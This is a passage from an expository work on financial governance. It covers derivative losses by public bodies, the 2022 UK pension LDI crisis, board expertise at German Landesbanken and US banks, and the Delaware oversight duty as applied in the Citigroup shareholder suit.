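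Education is a poor measure of whether these borrowers understood their loans. A doctor or lawyer may know nothing about currency bets, and the German judges refused to assume that Ille's economist understood the risk because of their training. The timing of the loans shows that politicians wanted the low opening rate, but not that they had worked out the later cost. Anyone with a pocket calculator could have used the formula above to work out what the loan would cost if the dollar fell to 0.80 francs, but a mayor who needed the savings before an election had little reason to try. Many of these borrowers therefore seem to have been unwilling to learn about the risk, even if few of them could have valued the loan.

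Local taxpayers paid much of the bill. Lyon spent €425 million to get out of loans with a face value of €217 million. From 2014 the state paid half of such exit costs for more than 600 local governments and raised half of its share from a tax on banks, which left local taxpayers paying half of the total and national taxpayers a quarter. *Financial Innovation And Local Governments* (Fajeau, Ligonnière and Mayol, 2025) followed 35,000 municipalities from 2000 to 2018 and found that those exposed to such loans cut investment sharply after the crisis began.

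French local governments cannot legally default, and Pérignon and Vallée think this may have limited the banks' losses. They contrast France with Jefferson County, Alabama, which financed its sewers with variable-rate debt and swaps. The county went bankrupt in 2011, and its creditors had to accept part of the loss.

### Three answers from English courts

English judges heard three well-known cases about public bodies and derivatives. None turned only on whether the buyer had understood the contract.

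| Buyer | What decided the case | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hammersmith and Fulham, a London council (1991) | Councils had no legal power to sign swaps | The banks |
| Leipzig's municipal water company (2014–2018) | Bribery and a conflict of interest | UBS |
| Libyan Investment Authority (2016) | Goldman Sachs was a seller, not a trusted adviser | The Libyan public |

Hammersmith and Fulham council built up a huge position in interest-rate swaps. According to a book quoted in the online article *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham LBC*, no elected member of the council knew what its finance department was doing, and the finance officers themselves may not have understood it. The council's auditor challenged the swaps. The banks replied that a council with the power to borrow must also have the power to manage the interest on its debts. Maitland Chambers' *Hazell v Hammersmith & Fulham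 LBC (1991)* explains that the judges found this argument inconsistent with Parliament's detailed rules for council borrowing.

The House of Lords' *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council and Others* (1991) held that councils had no legal capacity to enter into swaps, whether to fix their interest costs or to gamble, so the swaps were void. Banks could no longer collect what councils owed them under the swaps, although in later cases they recovered money they had paid out. Ordinary lenders were safer because the law did not require them to check that a council had the power to borrow (Hansard, 1991). The ruling protected local taxpayers without requiring any councillor to understand a swap, but it also took away a tool that some councils had used to reduce risk.

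In Leipzig the problem was corruption. In 2006 and 2007 the city's water company sold protection to UBS, for a premium, against losses on pools of corporate debt with a notional value of more than $400 million. Brick Court Chambers' *UBS v KWL litigation concludes* (2018) reports that the contracts became a total loss in the financial crisis. It then emerged that the water company's financial advisers had bribed its managing director and worked with UBS to sell the company the contracts without regard to its interests.

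The trial judge set the contracts aside in 2014 and called the bank's conduct "a case study in how not to conduct investment banking", according to *Further victory for Leipzig Water Authority* by Addleshaw Goddard, the water company's lawyers. He thought neither side had behaved creditably. The Court of Appeal upheld the result by two votes to one, and the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal in April 2018. The managing director had been paid to agree to the contracts, so a course on derivatives would not have helped.

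### A sovereign fund that pleaded inexperience

Libya set up its sovereign wealth fund after the United Nations and the United States lifted sanctions. The High Court's judgment in *Libyan Investment Authority v Goldman Sachs* (2016) records that the fund had at least $30 billion to manage. Between January and April 2008, it paid Goldman Sachs about $1.2 billion for nine derivatives linked to the share prices of Citigroup and five European companies.

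Each derivative would pay out after three years only if the share price had risen. For example, the fund spent $200 million for the gains on about 22 million Citigroup shares, three times as many as it could have bought outright. In simplified terms, a 20 percent rise on $600 million of shares would have paid $120 million, $80 million less than the fund had spent. The fund needed a 33 percent rise to break even. All the share prices fell, and the fund lost the whole $1.2 billion.

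The fund told the court that it had thought it was buying shares, and that Goldman Sachs had exploited its inexperience through training, hospitality and a banker who worked alongside its staff. Mrs Justice Rose dismissed the claim. She found that the relationship had remained an ordinary one between bank and client, and that the fund's investment staff had exaggerated their lack of sophistication. One of them had produced spreadsheets showing what the trades would return at different share prices. No rule required Goldman Sachs to sell the fund only suitable products. Deutsche Bank had a contract to advise Ille, which explains much of the difference between the two outcomes.

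One of the fund's directors testified that no one on the board had experience with derivatives and that they "were not in a position to 'second guess'" the details. The judge accepted that the directors knew their limits. Their one remedy was to tell management to hire outside advisers, but by this director's account they never checked whether it had done so.

The judge also looked at why the fund wanted such risky trades. Management believed it had to earn $3 billion a year for the government's budget from about $10 billion of investments, a return of 30 percent, while the rest of the money stayed in cash. Even Goldman Sachs's expert witness accepted that no sensible sovereign fund would manage its money this way. Ordinary shares could not be expected to earn 30 percent a year, so a better explanation of the trades might only have led management to look for other risky investments.

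### British pension funds in September 2022

In 2022, borrowing that was meant to make British pension schemes safer caught their trustees unprepared. Most of the schemes belonged to private employers, but their trustees depended on specialists, as overseers of public money do.

A defined benefit scheme promises its members pensions set by a formula. When long-term interest rates fall, it needs more money today to cover those promises. Liability-driven investment (LDI) offsets this risk with assets that gain value when rates fall, mainly British government bonds (gilts). Leverage lets the scheme do this with only part of its money.

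Suppose a scheme has £100 million and owes pensions worth £120 million, with a duration of 20 years. To match the pensions it needs £120 million of gilts with the same duration, but it wants to keep £60 million in shares to help close the gap. It puts the other £40 million into an LDI fund, which borrows £80 million and buys £120 million of gilts.

If gilt yields rise by one percentage point, the gilts and the pensions owed both fall in value by about £24 million, so the scheme is no worse off overall. But the LDI fund now has £16 million of its own money and £96 million of gilts, so its leverage has risen from 3 to 6. To bring it back to 3, the trustees must send £16 million in cash, or the fund must sell half its gilts. If it sells and yields then fall back, the pensions rise in value by £24 million but the remaining gilts by only £12 million.

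Gilt yields rose sharply after the government's "mini-Budget" of 23 September 2022. WTW's *Work and Pensions Committee publishes LDI report* (2023) explains that many schemes could not post collateral quickly enough, so LDI funds had to sell gilts when there were few buyers. The sales pushed yields higher until the Bank of England began buying gilts on 28 September.

Two parliamentary committees examined what had gone wrong. In February 2023 the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee called for regulation of the investment consultants who advise trustees. In June the House of Commons Work and Pensions Committee found weak governance and oversight, risks from leverage and gaps in the data (Greenwood, *WPC report calls for improved governance in LDI DB schemes*, 2023). The government and the Pensions Regulator accepted several of the committee's recommendations and promised further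 analysis (Work and Pensions Committee, *DB pensions with Liability Driven Investments (LDIs)*, 2023).

We cannot tell from a finding of weak governance what individual trustees understood. A trustee could know that LDI protected the scheme against falling interest rates without ever asking how much cash the scheme would need within a week if rates rose. The usual measure of a scheme's health, the gap between its assets and the pensions it owes, would not have prompted the question, because in the example above that gap stays at £20 million throughout.

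In March 2023 the Bank of England recommended that LDI funds be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. The scheme in the example would need about £60 million in its LDI fund to meet that standard, which leaves £40 million for shares instead of £60 million.

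## Board expertise, the German Landesbanken and the evidence

A director of Libya's sovereign fund and a deputy mayor of Saint-Étienne both said they lacked the knowledge to judge their institutions' contracts. The evidence is mixed on whether appointing overseers who know more about finance would help. Germany's state-owned regional banks, the Landesbanken, had politicians on their boards and lost heavily in 2007 and 2008, which seems to support appointing experts. In the United States, however, banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk before the crisis and did worse in it.

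### Expertise, independence and willingness to challenge

Researchers measure board expertise from directors' biographies, counting degrees in business or economics, jobs in banks or financial markets, and experience of running companies. Expertise is separate from independence, which means that a director does not work for the bank and has no close ties to its managers. Citigroup's Robert Rubin had plenty of expertise but also advised the managers he was supposed to oversee. A mayor on a bank's board may be independent of the managers and still be unable to understand their plans.

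Neither quality guarantees that a director will challenge the chief executive. That depends on character and incentives, which don't appear on a CV. Biographies can therefore suggest whether a board lacked skills, but not whether anybody gave it the facts or it was willing to act on them.

### State banks with guaranteed debt

A German bank has a management board, which runs it, and a supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the managers. The Landesbanken began as lenders for regional development and as central banks for local savings banks, and grew into international banks. In *Aufsichtsratskontrolle und strategische Agenda-Setzung in Landesbanken*, the political scientists König and Wruuck (2011) write that the banks' owners were mostly state governments, municipalities and savings banks. The owners filled the supervisory boards with people such as finance ministers, mayors and the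 heads of savings bank associations.

These public owners also guaranteed the banks' debts, so lenders charged low interest whatever the banks did with the money. The guarantees ended gradually under European competition law, and debts that a Landesbank took on before July 2005 could stay guaranteed for up to another ten years. The banks therefore had four years, from 2001 to 2005, to borrow cheaply before new debts lost the guarantee. They issued more bonds, and König and Wruuck cite research suggesting that much of the money went into riskier loans and off-balance-sheet vehicles.

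Suppose such a vehicle, a company separate from the bank, borrows €10 billion for a few months at a time to buy mortgage securities that pay 0.2 percentage points more than the loans cost. It earns €20 million a year. To reassure the vehicle's lenders, the bank promises to provide the €10 billion if they refuse to renew. If the bank has €1 billion of its own money, a 10 percent fall in the securities' value could wipe that out, yet the bank's published balance sheet shows neither the securities nor the debt.

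Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, doubt that the cheap borrowing did much harm, because state banks had lower leverage than private ones in 2006 and 2007. But they measured leverage from balance sheets, so their figures would leave out the vehicle in this example.

### Sachsen LB and the other rescues

Sachsen LB belonged to the state of Saxony and to a holding group of savings banks and local authorities. Between 2001 and 2005 its bond issues rose to more than fifteen times their level in the two years before, the largest increase among the eight Landesbanken for which König and Wruuck cite figures. It also used off-balance-sheet vehicles most heavily. For a while its financial market business earned high profits, which gave the supervisory board little reason to worry.

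In August 2007 investors stopped renewing their loans to Sachsen LB's main investment vehicle, the Dublin-based Ormond Quay. Other public banks replaced the loans with a credit line, commonly reported as €17.3 billion. LBBW, the larger Landesbank of Baden-Württemberg, then took over Sachsen LB, and Saxony guaranteed up to €2.75 billion of losses on Sachsen LB's securities. Sachsen LB's loss for 2007 was only about 1 percent of its assets, but 45 percent of its equity.

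König and Wruuck argue that managers could not have taken such risks without at least the tacit consent of the supervisory board. Their argument does not establish whether board members knew the size of the credit promises but lacked the skill to see the danger, or saw only the profits and were uninformed about the risk.

Four other Landesbanken needed public aid. The table shows their results, taken from König and Wruuck. The figures for Sachsen LB and WestLB are from 2007 accounts because the crisis hit those two banks first.

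| Landesbank | Largest owner's share | Profit or loss, as a share of equity | Public aid by 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSH Nordbank | 35% | −130% | Yes |
| BayernLB | 50% | −46% | Yes |
| Sachsen LB | 63% | −45% | Yes |
| LBBW | 36% | −42% | Yes |
| WestLB | 32% | −34% | Yes |
| SaarLB | 75% | −31% | No |
| Helaba | 85% | −1% | No |
| NordLB | 42% | +0.4% | No |
| Landesbank Berlin | 100% | +0.5% | No |
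| Bremer Landesbank | 93% | +4% | No |

HSH Nordbank and BayernLB shifted strongly from corporate lending towards financial markets between 2003 and 2007. According to commonly reported figures, Bavaria put €10 billion into BayernLB, while Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein gave HSH Nordbank €3 billion of capital and a €10 billion guarantee. WestLB's owners first agreed to inject €2 billion, then a few weeks later raised their guarantees to €5 billion so that the bank could move €23 billion of risky business into a separate vehicle. These sums cannot be added together to give a total cost, because a guarantee costs taxpayers only what they eventually pay out under it.

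Earlier losses had given the owners plenty of warning. WestLB had lost money on currency trading in the 1970s and on unsecured investments in the Russian crisis of 1998, and it lost almost €4 billion in 2003. Hau and Thum cite the International Monetary Fund's calculation that public owners put nearly €9 billion of new capital into the Landesbanken between 1991 and 2005.

### 593 biographies

The economists Hau and Thum tested whether board expertise was related to these losses. They gathered the biographies of all 593 supervisory board members at the 29 German banks with more than €40 billion of assets, 13 of which were state-owned. Each member could score one point on each of 14 criteria, of which three covered education, six finance experience and five management experience.

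Among board members who represented the owners, 37 percent at private banks had worked in financial markets, compared with 10 percent at state banks. For experience in American financial markets, the figures were 21 percent and 3 percent. In a column for VoxEU, Hau and Thum add that foreign banks had only a small share of the German market, so the private and state banks they compared faced much the same competition and rules.

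They had usable loss figures for 25 banks, covering the period from January 2007 to September 2008. Boards with more finance experience had significantly lower losses, while education and management experience made no clear difference. On a logarithmic scale, a board one standard deviation above the average in finance experience went with a ratio of losses to assets that was lower by 0.46. Hau and Thum read this as a 46 percent reduction, which is an approximation. The exact conversion is

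1 − e<sup>−0.46</sup> = 37 percent.

The same approximation explains why two figures in their study seem to conflict. They put state banks' losses, adjusted for size, at three times those of private banks, but also at 73 to 110 percent higher. Converted exactly, the second range is 2.1 to 3.0 times private banks' losses.

Weak boards and losses could be linked because reckless chief executives arrange to have weak boards. Hau and Thum therefore predicted each board's expertise from state ownership and the share of political appointees, which a chief executive cannot choose. Banks whose boards had low predicted expertise also had higher losses.

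This method works only if state ownership affects losses through board expertise alone, and it probably affected them in other ways too. State banks had access to guaranteed debt. They also had a weak core business. Before the crisis, they earned an average profit of about €40,000 a year per employee, compared with €200,000 at private banks, although profits varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. Hau and Thum suggest that unskilled boards may have caused this weakness by choosing poor managers, who then gambled to make up for low profits. They ruled out the explanation that state banks could not afford good executives, because pay was only about 10 percent lower.

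### Boards with too many owners

All the Landesbanken had public owners and political boards, but Helaba and NordLB came through with little damage. König and Wruuck think the number of owners mattered. Suppose a state government wants its bank to lend to local employers, while the savings banks want cheap services from it. Both may dislike the managers' plan to buy foreign securities, but they cannot impose another plan until they agree on one, and the managers, knowing this, can go ahead. Training such a board in finance would not help it stop the purchases, because its members might already understand the risk perfectly.

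In the table, banks with more concentrated ownership tended to lose less relative to their equity (rank correlation −0.64). With only ten banks, a correlation this strong would turn up by chance about one time in 20.

Two banks don't fit the theory well. NordLB had five owners and no loss, while Sachsen LB had a majority owner and a large loss. König and Wruuck reply that Sachsen LB's majority owner was itself a group of bodies with different interests. That is reasonable, but the same reasoning should then apply to SaarLB, which belonged mostly to BayernLB, and Bremer Landesbank, which belonged mostly to NordLB. SaarLB lost 31 percent of its equity, which supports the theory, but Bremer Landesbank made a profit, which counts against it.

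Evidence from Spain's savings banks, the *cajas*, is also mixed. *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (Hau, Radach and Thum, 2024) summarises research by Cuñat and Garicano on 30 of these banks between 2007 and 2009. Political influence on the board had no clear effect on lending or loan performance, though it was associated with worse changes in credit ratings. A later study of 45 Spanish banks linked financial market experience on the board to higher returns.

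### Little change by 2023

Since 2009, German law has required a bank's supervisory board as a whole to have the knowledge, skills and experience to monitor its managers. Hau and colleagues checked the result by scoring boards again in 2023 on the same 14 criteria. Only 17 of the original 29 banks remained, nine private and eight public.

Most scores had risen slightly, but public banks were still far behind in finance and management experience. The ranking of banks had hardly changed in 15 years. Hau and colleagues blame a vague legal standard and weak enforcement, noting that the regulator, BaFin, has rejected very few candidates since 2010. Politicians may also value board seats for their influence over regional lending, and a state government would lose some of that influence if it gave the seats to retired bankers.

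Hau and colleagues also list 17 entries from earlier research on board expertise around the world and conclude that most of it supports their view, but their list omits the best-known study that found the opposite.

### American boards with more experts

In *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2010) studied between 193 and 322 American banks a year from 2003 to 2008, all with more than $1 billion of assets. They counted an independent director as a financial expert if he or she worked at a financial firm, held a finance job elsewhere, such as treasurer, taught finance or a related subject, or invested professionally. By this test, about a quarter of the banks had no independent expert, and JPMorgan Chase had two among its 12 independent directors.

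Before the crisis, banks with a higher proportion of experts on their boards had riskier shares, and the large ones held less capital. Shareholders benefited from this in 2006, but in 2007 and 2008 these banks had worse share returns than others. Once Minton and colleagues allowed for property lending, deposits and mortgage securities, the difference in 2007 and 2008 disappeared for the whole sample but remained for the larger banks. Banks with more experts were no more likely to need government capital.

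Minton and colleagues warn against concluding that the experts caused the risk. A bank that plans to trade complicated securities has good reason to recruit directors who understand them. Without those directors, it might have lost more.

The German and American results conflict less than they seem to. The American study counts an accountant or an economics professor as an expert, whereas the German finance score requires work experience in banking or markets. The boards also started with different levels of financial expertise. Someone who has traded bonds might stop a board of mayors from making an elementary mistake, but another financier on a Wall Street board may only make it more comfortable with risk.

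Board independence also has a mixed record. Minton and colleagues found that the shares of banks with more independent directors were less risky before the crisis, but that these banks were more likely to receive government capital during it.

### Risk officers with power

Expertise among a bank's staff may matter more than expertise on its board, provided the staff have enough authority. The finance researchers Ellul and Yerramilli scored the 72 largest American bank holding companies on six signs of strong risk management. Two were whether the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other four covered the officer's remit and rank, and the experience and meetings of the board's risk committee.

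About 80 percent of these banks had a chief risk officer, but only 40 percent gave the officer executive rank. The officer earned, on average, 31 percent of the chief executive's pay. *Bank Governance* (Becht, Bolton and Roell, 2026) reports that banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and smaller extreme losses during it. The officer's pay relative to the chief executive's mattered most. The score made little difference in normal years.

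A risk officer's high pay is more likely a sign that the officer's objections count than a cause of better risk measurement. The investment bank Lehman Brothers removed its chief risk officer in 2007, reportedly for opposing the build-up of risky and illiquid investments. Here again, cautious banks may both pay their risk officers well and take less risk, so raising a risk officer's pay might not reduce the risk a bank takes.

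### What risk committees do

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required large American banks to set up a risk committee of the board. The requirement is a better test than most because some banks already had a committee by choice, while others set one up only because the law forced them to.

Researchers who followed American banks from 2003 to 2018 found little sign that the committees had reduced risk. In 2006, 24 of the 61 banks above the law's $10 billion threshold had one. Their shares were no less volatile than those of the other banks, their loan losses were no smaller, and their share returns in the crisis were no better. Banks that added a committee only because of the law took no less risk afterwards. Among banks that had set one up voluntarily, those with more experts on the committee had fewer bad loans and better returns for the risk taken. But boards that volunteer and then recruit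 experts presumably care about risk already, so the experts may not explain the better results.

The same researchers interviewed the chairs of 14 bank risk committees in 2017. The chairs dealt mainly with the chief risk officer and often spoke to that officer directly, which lets them bypass the chief executive. They said they spent about half of their meeting time on regulatory matters. The full group of 19 chairs, which included some from other financial firms, also rated how often their committees disagreed with management over risk policy. The average was 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (the highest). The chairs were not neutral witnesses, and the low score could mean either that managers and directors had settled their differences before the meeting or that directors rarely challenged anything.

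### Did shareholders want the risk?

Becht and colleagues argue that shareholders, boards and managers together shifted risk to creditors and taxpayers, and they reject the idea that bank boards mainly lacked skill. Economists call this risk-shifting. They illustrate it with a bank that has $30 of assets and $30 of debt, so its shares are worth nothing if it closes today. The bank can spend $10 on a project with a 10 percent chance of paying $80 and a 90 percent chance of paying nothing.

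| Outcome | Chance | Assets afterwards | Shareholders | Creditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 10% | $100 | Gain $70 | Repaid in full |
| Failure | 90% | $20 | Lose nothing | Lose $10 |

On average, shareholders gain $7 and creditors lose $9. The project destroys $2 of value, but a board that works for the shareholders should approve it. Ordinary creditors would expect this and either refuse to lend or charge more interest. Bank depositors have less reason to care, because the government insures their deposits, and large lenders may expect a rescue. Taxpayers then carry much of the risk.

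A financial expert on this board would understand the project better but still vote for it, so the directors would be unwilling rather than unskilled. Becht and colleagues therefore think independent directors, share-based pay and shareholder votes on pay make banks more dangerous. They would rather pay executives partly in debt that loses its value if the bank fails, and give creditors and deposit insurers seats on the board.

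Becht and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that lenders shift risk onto their creditors. When interest rates rose in 2004, the American subprime lender New Century moved into riskier loans and raised the share of profits it paid out from 5 percent to 90 percent. In the 1980s, savings institutions without shareholders took less risk than those with shareholders. When the Federal Reserve restricted large banks' payouts to shareholders in 2020, the banks' shares fell and their debt gained value, which suggests that the payouts had come at creditors' expense. However, a study of fragile Italian banks found that they reduced their risk in a crisis, although Becht and colleagues question whether the study measured risk-shifting.

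The theory fits the Landesbanken less well, because the public bodies that owned most of them had also guaranteed their debts. Owners gain nothing by shifting losses onto creditors if they have promised to repay those creditors themselves. Becht and colleagues accept that the Landesbanken's boards approved strategies they did not fully understand.

### Credit Suisse's directors

Both sides cite Credit Suisse as evidence. Hau and colleagues point to its 2015 board appointments, which included Severin Schwan, head of the drug company Roche, as vice-chairman and Sebastian Thrun, an expert on self-driving cars. They quote the financial journalist Dirk Schütz, who called the board's banking expertise "meagre". A similar complaint applies to Silicon Valley Bank, where none of the seven directors on the risk committee had held a senior risk management job.

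Becht and colleagues reply that Credit Suisse's board did what its shareholders asked. In 2017, after 40 percent of votes went against its pay report, the bank began basing executive pay on shareholder returns instead of its capital ratio. It also raised the number of shares the chief executive had to own. Over ten years it paid more than 33 billion Swiss francs in variable pay while making a total loss of 2.1 billion.

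The pay figures are damaging, but they show at least as clearly that employees gained at the shareholders' expense as that shareholders gained at the creditors' expense. The bank still met its capital requirements after the Archegos default, so its shareholders bore that loss, and by March 2023 their shares had lost nearly all their value. Neither kind of gain explains why nobody had told the board about Archegos.

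### Evidence that could separate the two views

If boards mainly lacked skill, adding experts should reduce losses whoever owns the bank. If the problem was risk-shifting, experts should increase risk at banks with outside shareholders and little capital, but not at banks whose owners must cover the losses. Germany's private banks had outside shareholders and more expert boards, yet lost less than the state banks. This counts against a simple version of risk-shifting, though the American results support it.

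HSH Nordbank was the only Landesbank with private investors, who held about 27 percent, and it had the largest loss relative to equity, as risk-shifting predicts. But it also had the most divided ownership of the ten and political appointees on its board. Its case therefore fits all three theories, which makes it hard to choose between them.

A larger sample would not solve this problem if banks keep choosing their own directors. A better test would be a law requiring banks above a certain size to put experts on their boards, because researchers could then compare banks just above and just below the cutoff. Dodd-Frank came close, but it required a committee rather than a board full of experts. The German law aimed at expertise, but boards changed so little that it provides almost no evidence of whether expertise helps.

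Documents from before a loss could also help show whether directors shifted risk deliberately, which would require them to have seen that a bet might fail and expected somebody else to pay. At UBS and Citigroup, the evidence suggests instead that the specialists believed their super-senior tranches were safe. Shareholders can still push a bank into dangerous risks without anyone planning it, if they reward high returns and never ask where the returns come from.

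## The legal duty of oversight and the Citigroup suit

Five days after Charles Prince resigned as Citigroup's chief executive in November 2007, shareholders sued to make its directors repay the bank for its mortgage losses. Citigroup, like many large American companies, is incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law sets its directors' duties. A Delaware judge dismissed nearly all of the claims in February 2009, before anyone had testified. Under the rules he applied, directors seldom have to pay for misunderstanding a business risk, though they may have to pay for ignoring a crime.

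### Care, loyalty and business judgment

Directors owe the company and its shareholders duties of care and loyalty, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. Care requires them to inform themselves and pay attention, and loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company rather than for themselves.

The business judgment rule limits how far a court will examine a board's decisions. Courts presume that the directors were informed, honest and trying to serve the company. Shareholders can rebut this presumption by showing a conflict of interest or gross negligence in how the board reached its decision, but not by showing that the decision was bad. *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996), the leading opinion on oversight, says that even a "stupid" or "irrational" decision creates no liability if the board followed a rational process or acted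 in good faith.

Allen, who headed Delaware's business court, reasoned that shareholders who wanted better judgment should have elected other directors. He quoted a ruling by Judge Learned Hand, who had refused to hold a passive and poorly qualified director liable because "directors are not specialists like lawyers or doctors".

Delaware added another protection for directors in the 1980s. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), its Supreme Court held directors liable for approving a merger after a single two-hour meeting. The state then let companies adopt charter clauses that exempt directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care, even if they were grossly negligent. These clauses cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith. Citigroup's charter had one, so its shareholders had to show bad faith.

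### The duty of oversight in *Caremark* and *Stone v. Ritter*

A company can also lose money through actions its board never voted on. Caremark was a health care company with about 7,000 employees and 90 branches. Prosecutors charged it with paying doctors to refer patients whose treatment the government funded. It pleaded guilty to one count of mail fraud and paid about $250 million in total. Its shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the staff.

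In 1963, Delaware's Supreme Court had said that directors with no cause for suspicion need not set up a "corporate system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing. Allen held that directors must still try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system that gives the board timely information about legal compliance and business performance. He left the board to judge how detailed the system should be.

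Allen ruled that directors were liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, and called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law for a plaintiff to win on. He thought the strict test probably helped shareholders, because qualified people would otherwise refuse to join boards. The case against Caremark's directors fell well short of that standard. They had ethics manuals, internal audits and a clean report from the accountants Price Waterhouse, and experts had told them that the contracts with doctors were contestable but lawful. Allen approved a settlement that created a new compliance committee and required no payment from the directors.

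Delaware's Supreme Court adopted his test ten years later. Holland (2006), in *Stone v. Ritter*, ruled on a suit against fifteen current and former directors of AmSouth, a bank that had paid about $50 million in fines and penalties over alleged breaches of money-laundering rules, as Richards, Layton & Finger's *The AmSouth Litigation* (2020) recounts. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit and set out two routes to liability:

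- the directors "utterly failed" to set up any system of reporting or controls; or
- they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, which kept them from learning about problems that needed their attention.

Ignoring a red flag, a warning that calls for action, falls under the second route. Under either route, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. *Stone v. Ritter* treats that knowing failure as disloyalty, which a charter cannot excuse. *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a summary by the law firm Morris James, says the ruling should comfort directors who worry about wrongdoing they knew nothing about.

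The test therefore covers directors who were unwilling to oversee and those who were uninformed because they never asked for reports. A director who receives regular reports but cannot understand them, or who trusts a faulty model, faces little risk of liability.

### Relying on experts

Under section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on company records or on reports from officers, employees and board committees. They are also protected when they rely in good faith on outside advisers, provided the adviser was chosen with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the adviser's expertise. A Citigroup director whose risk staff said the super-senior tranches were safe could use this defence.

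In *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the legal scholar Alexandros Rokas explains the limits of the defense that directors relied on experts. Courts demand "good faith, not blind reliance". Directors lose the protection if they accept only the advice they like, or if they learn from an employee's tip or their own expertise that the advice is wrong. They do not lose it merely because they should have known better. Delaware law also does not require them to check an expert's report themselves, although Australian law would.

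Directors can no longer rely on a risk report once they spot a flaw in it, which gives them some reason not to learn too much. A retired mayor on a bank's board can still rely on a report after missing a flaw that a bond trader would have noticed.

The statute does not mention software. It requires every director to be a "natural person", and it protects directors who rely on outside advice from "any other person" with expert competence. If a bank's risk officer presents an AI system's forecast to the board, directors can presumably rely on it as the officer's report. If the system sends its forecast directly to them, they would have to argue that the forecast is a company record or that the system is a person.

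### What Citigroup's shareholders pleaded

The shareholders, who included pension funds for public employees in New Orleans and Montgomery County, sued on Citigroup's behalf, so any damages would have gone to the bank. A company's board normally decides whether the company will sue. To sue without the board's approval, the shareholders had to give specific facts showing that most of the thirteen directors faced a substantial likelihood of personal liability and so could not judge the matter fairly.

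The shareholders' 86-page complaint listed warnings that the board had allegedly ignored. The economist Paul Krugman wrote in May 2005 that the housing market was approaching the final stage of a bubble. A year later the subprime lender Ameriquest closed all 229 of its retail offices. Another lender filed for bankruptcy in February 2007, rating agencies downgraded subprime bonds in July, and two Bear Stearns hedge funds failed at the start of August.

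The shareholders argued that these directors should have been unusually alert. Most of them sat on the committee that oversaw risk, and Citigroup classed the committee's members as financial experts. Nine had been on the board when the bank paid about $120 million over its dealings with Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud.

### Why most of the claims failed

Chandler, who now held Allen's old post as head of the court, began with the bank's charter, which allowed damages only for bad faith. He then turned to the reporting system. The plaintiffs accepted that Citigroup had one, and by their own account the risk committee met eleven times in 2006 and twelve times in 2007. They did not explain what was wrong with the procedures or how the directors knew, so they could not establish liability by the first route.

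On the second route, Chandler held that the warnings were public signs of a worsening mortgage market, not red flags in the legal sense, because none pointed to misconduct inside Citigroup. A director could read all of them and honestly conclude that the bank's holdings were still worth keeping. At most, he wrote, they were evidence of bad business decisions. The Enron affair didn't help the plaintiffs either, because it had nothing to do with subprime lending.

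Chandler's central premise was that failing to foresee a business risk is different from tolerating a crime. No board may decide that the company should break the law, so a judge can ask whether directors knew of a violation and let it continue. But a bank makes money by taking risks, and its board has to decide how much risk is worth taking. When a bet fails, a judge cannot easily tell whether the directors misjudged the odds or were unlucky. Hindsight makes this harder, because people who know an outcome exaggerate how predictable it was. Chandler added that if directors had to pay for failing to predict the crash, shareholders could just as logically sue them for failing to bet on it.

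The shareholders also claimed that the directors had misled them, for example about the liquidity puts. Chandler dismissed this claim because the complaint mostly accused the directors as a group and did not show what each one knew and when. He noted that the outcome might have been different if the shareholders had made allegations against individual directors.

The dismissal did not settle whether the board had done its job well. Chandler had to assume that the facts in the complaint were true and decide whether they were enough for the case to proceed. Those facts came largely from public documents, and much of what happened inside the bank emerged only in testimony in 2010. Richard Bowen's reports about fraudulent mortgages, if they reached the board as he said, would have been closer to a red flag than anything in the newspapers.

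### The claim about Prince's exit package

The one claim that survived concerned an agreement the board approved on the day Prince resigned. According to the plaintiffs, he would receive $68 million in salary, bonus and accumulated shares. He would also get an office, an assistant and a car with a driver for up to five years. In return, he promised not to compete with the bank, disparage it or recruit its staff, and gave up any claims against it.

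The plaintiffs called this waste, which in Delaware means an exchange so one-sided that no sensible businessperson would think the company got fair value. Chandler let the claim proceed because he could not tell how much of the money was extra or what Prince's promises were worth. He dismissed a similar claim about $645 million that Citigroup spent buying back its own shares in early 2007, because the bank had paid the market price.

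The directors therefore had to answer for Prince's $68 million package but not for the $55 billion exposure. This follows from Chandler's reasoning, because a court can compare what Prince gave with what he received without deciding how risky a mortgage security was in 2006.

### The AIG ruling two weeks earlier

On 10 February 2009, the same court let shareholders proceed with a suit against former executives of the insurer AIG. Chandler cited that decision as a stark contrast to the Citigroup case. The AIG complaint alleged widespread financial fraud involving managers at the highest levels, and the judge, Leo Strine, said the complaint supported the claim that those managers had led a "criminal organization". He thought it unlikely that anyone could carry out such large schemes without the head of the division knowing.

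The alleged fraud dated from earlier in the decade and had nothing to do with the guarantees that brought AIG down. The contrast also makes the difference between fraud and risk seem more important than it was. As Chandler acknowledged in a footnote, the AIG plaintiffs faced an easier standard. They did not have to give specific facts showing that the board could not decide fairly whether to sue.

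### Does the rule reward boards for not understanding?

Critics of the Citigroup ruling argue that it gives directors too little reason to learn. Under Delaware law, directors are safest if they attend every meeting, receive every report and ask nothing that might turn up a red flag. Gentile and Christensen (2009), in *In re Citigroup*, suggest defining a red flag as information that gives the board an immediately known duty to act. News that gets slightly worse each week may never meet this definition. Subprime losses grew in this way, so directors could watch the danger build for a year without having a legal duty to respond.

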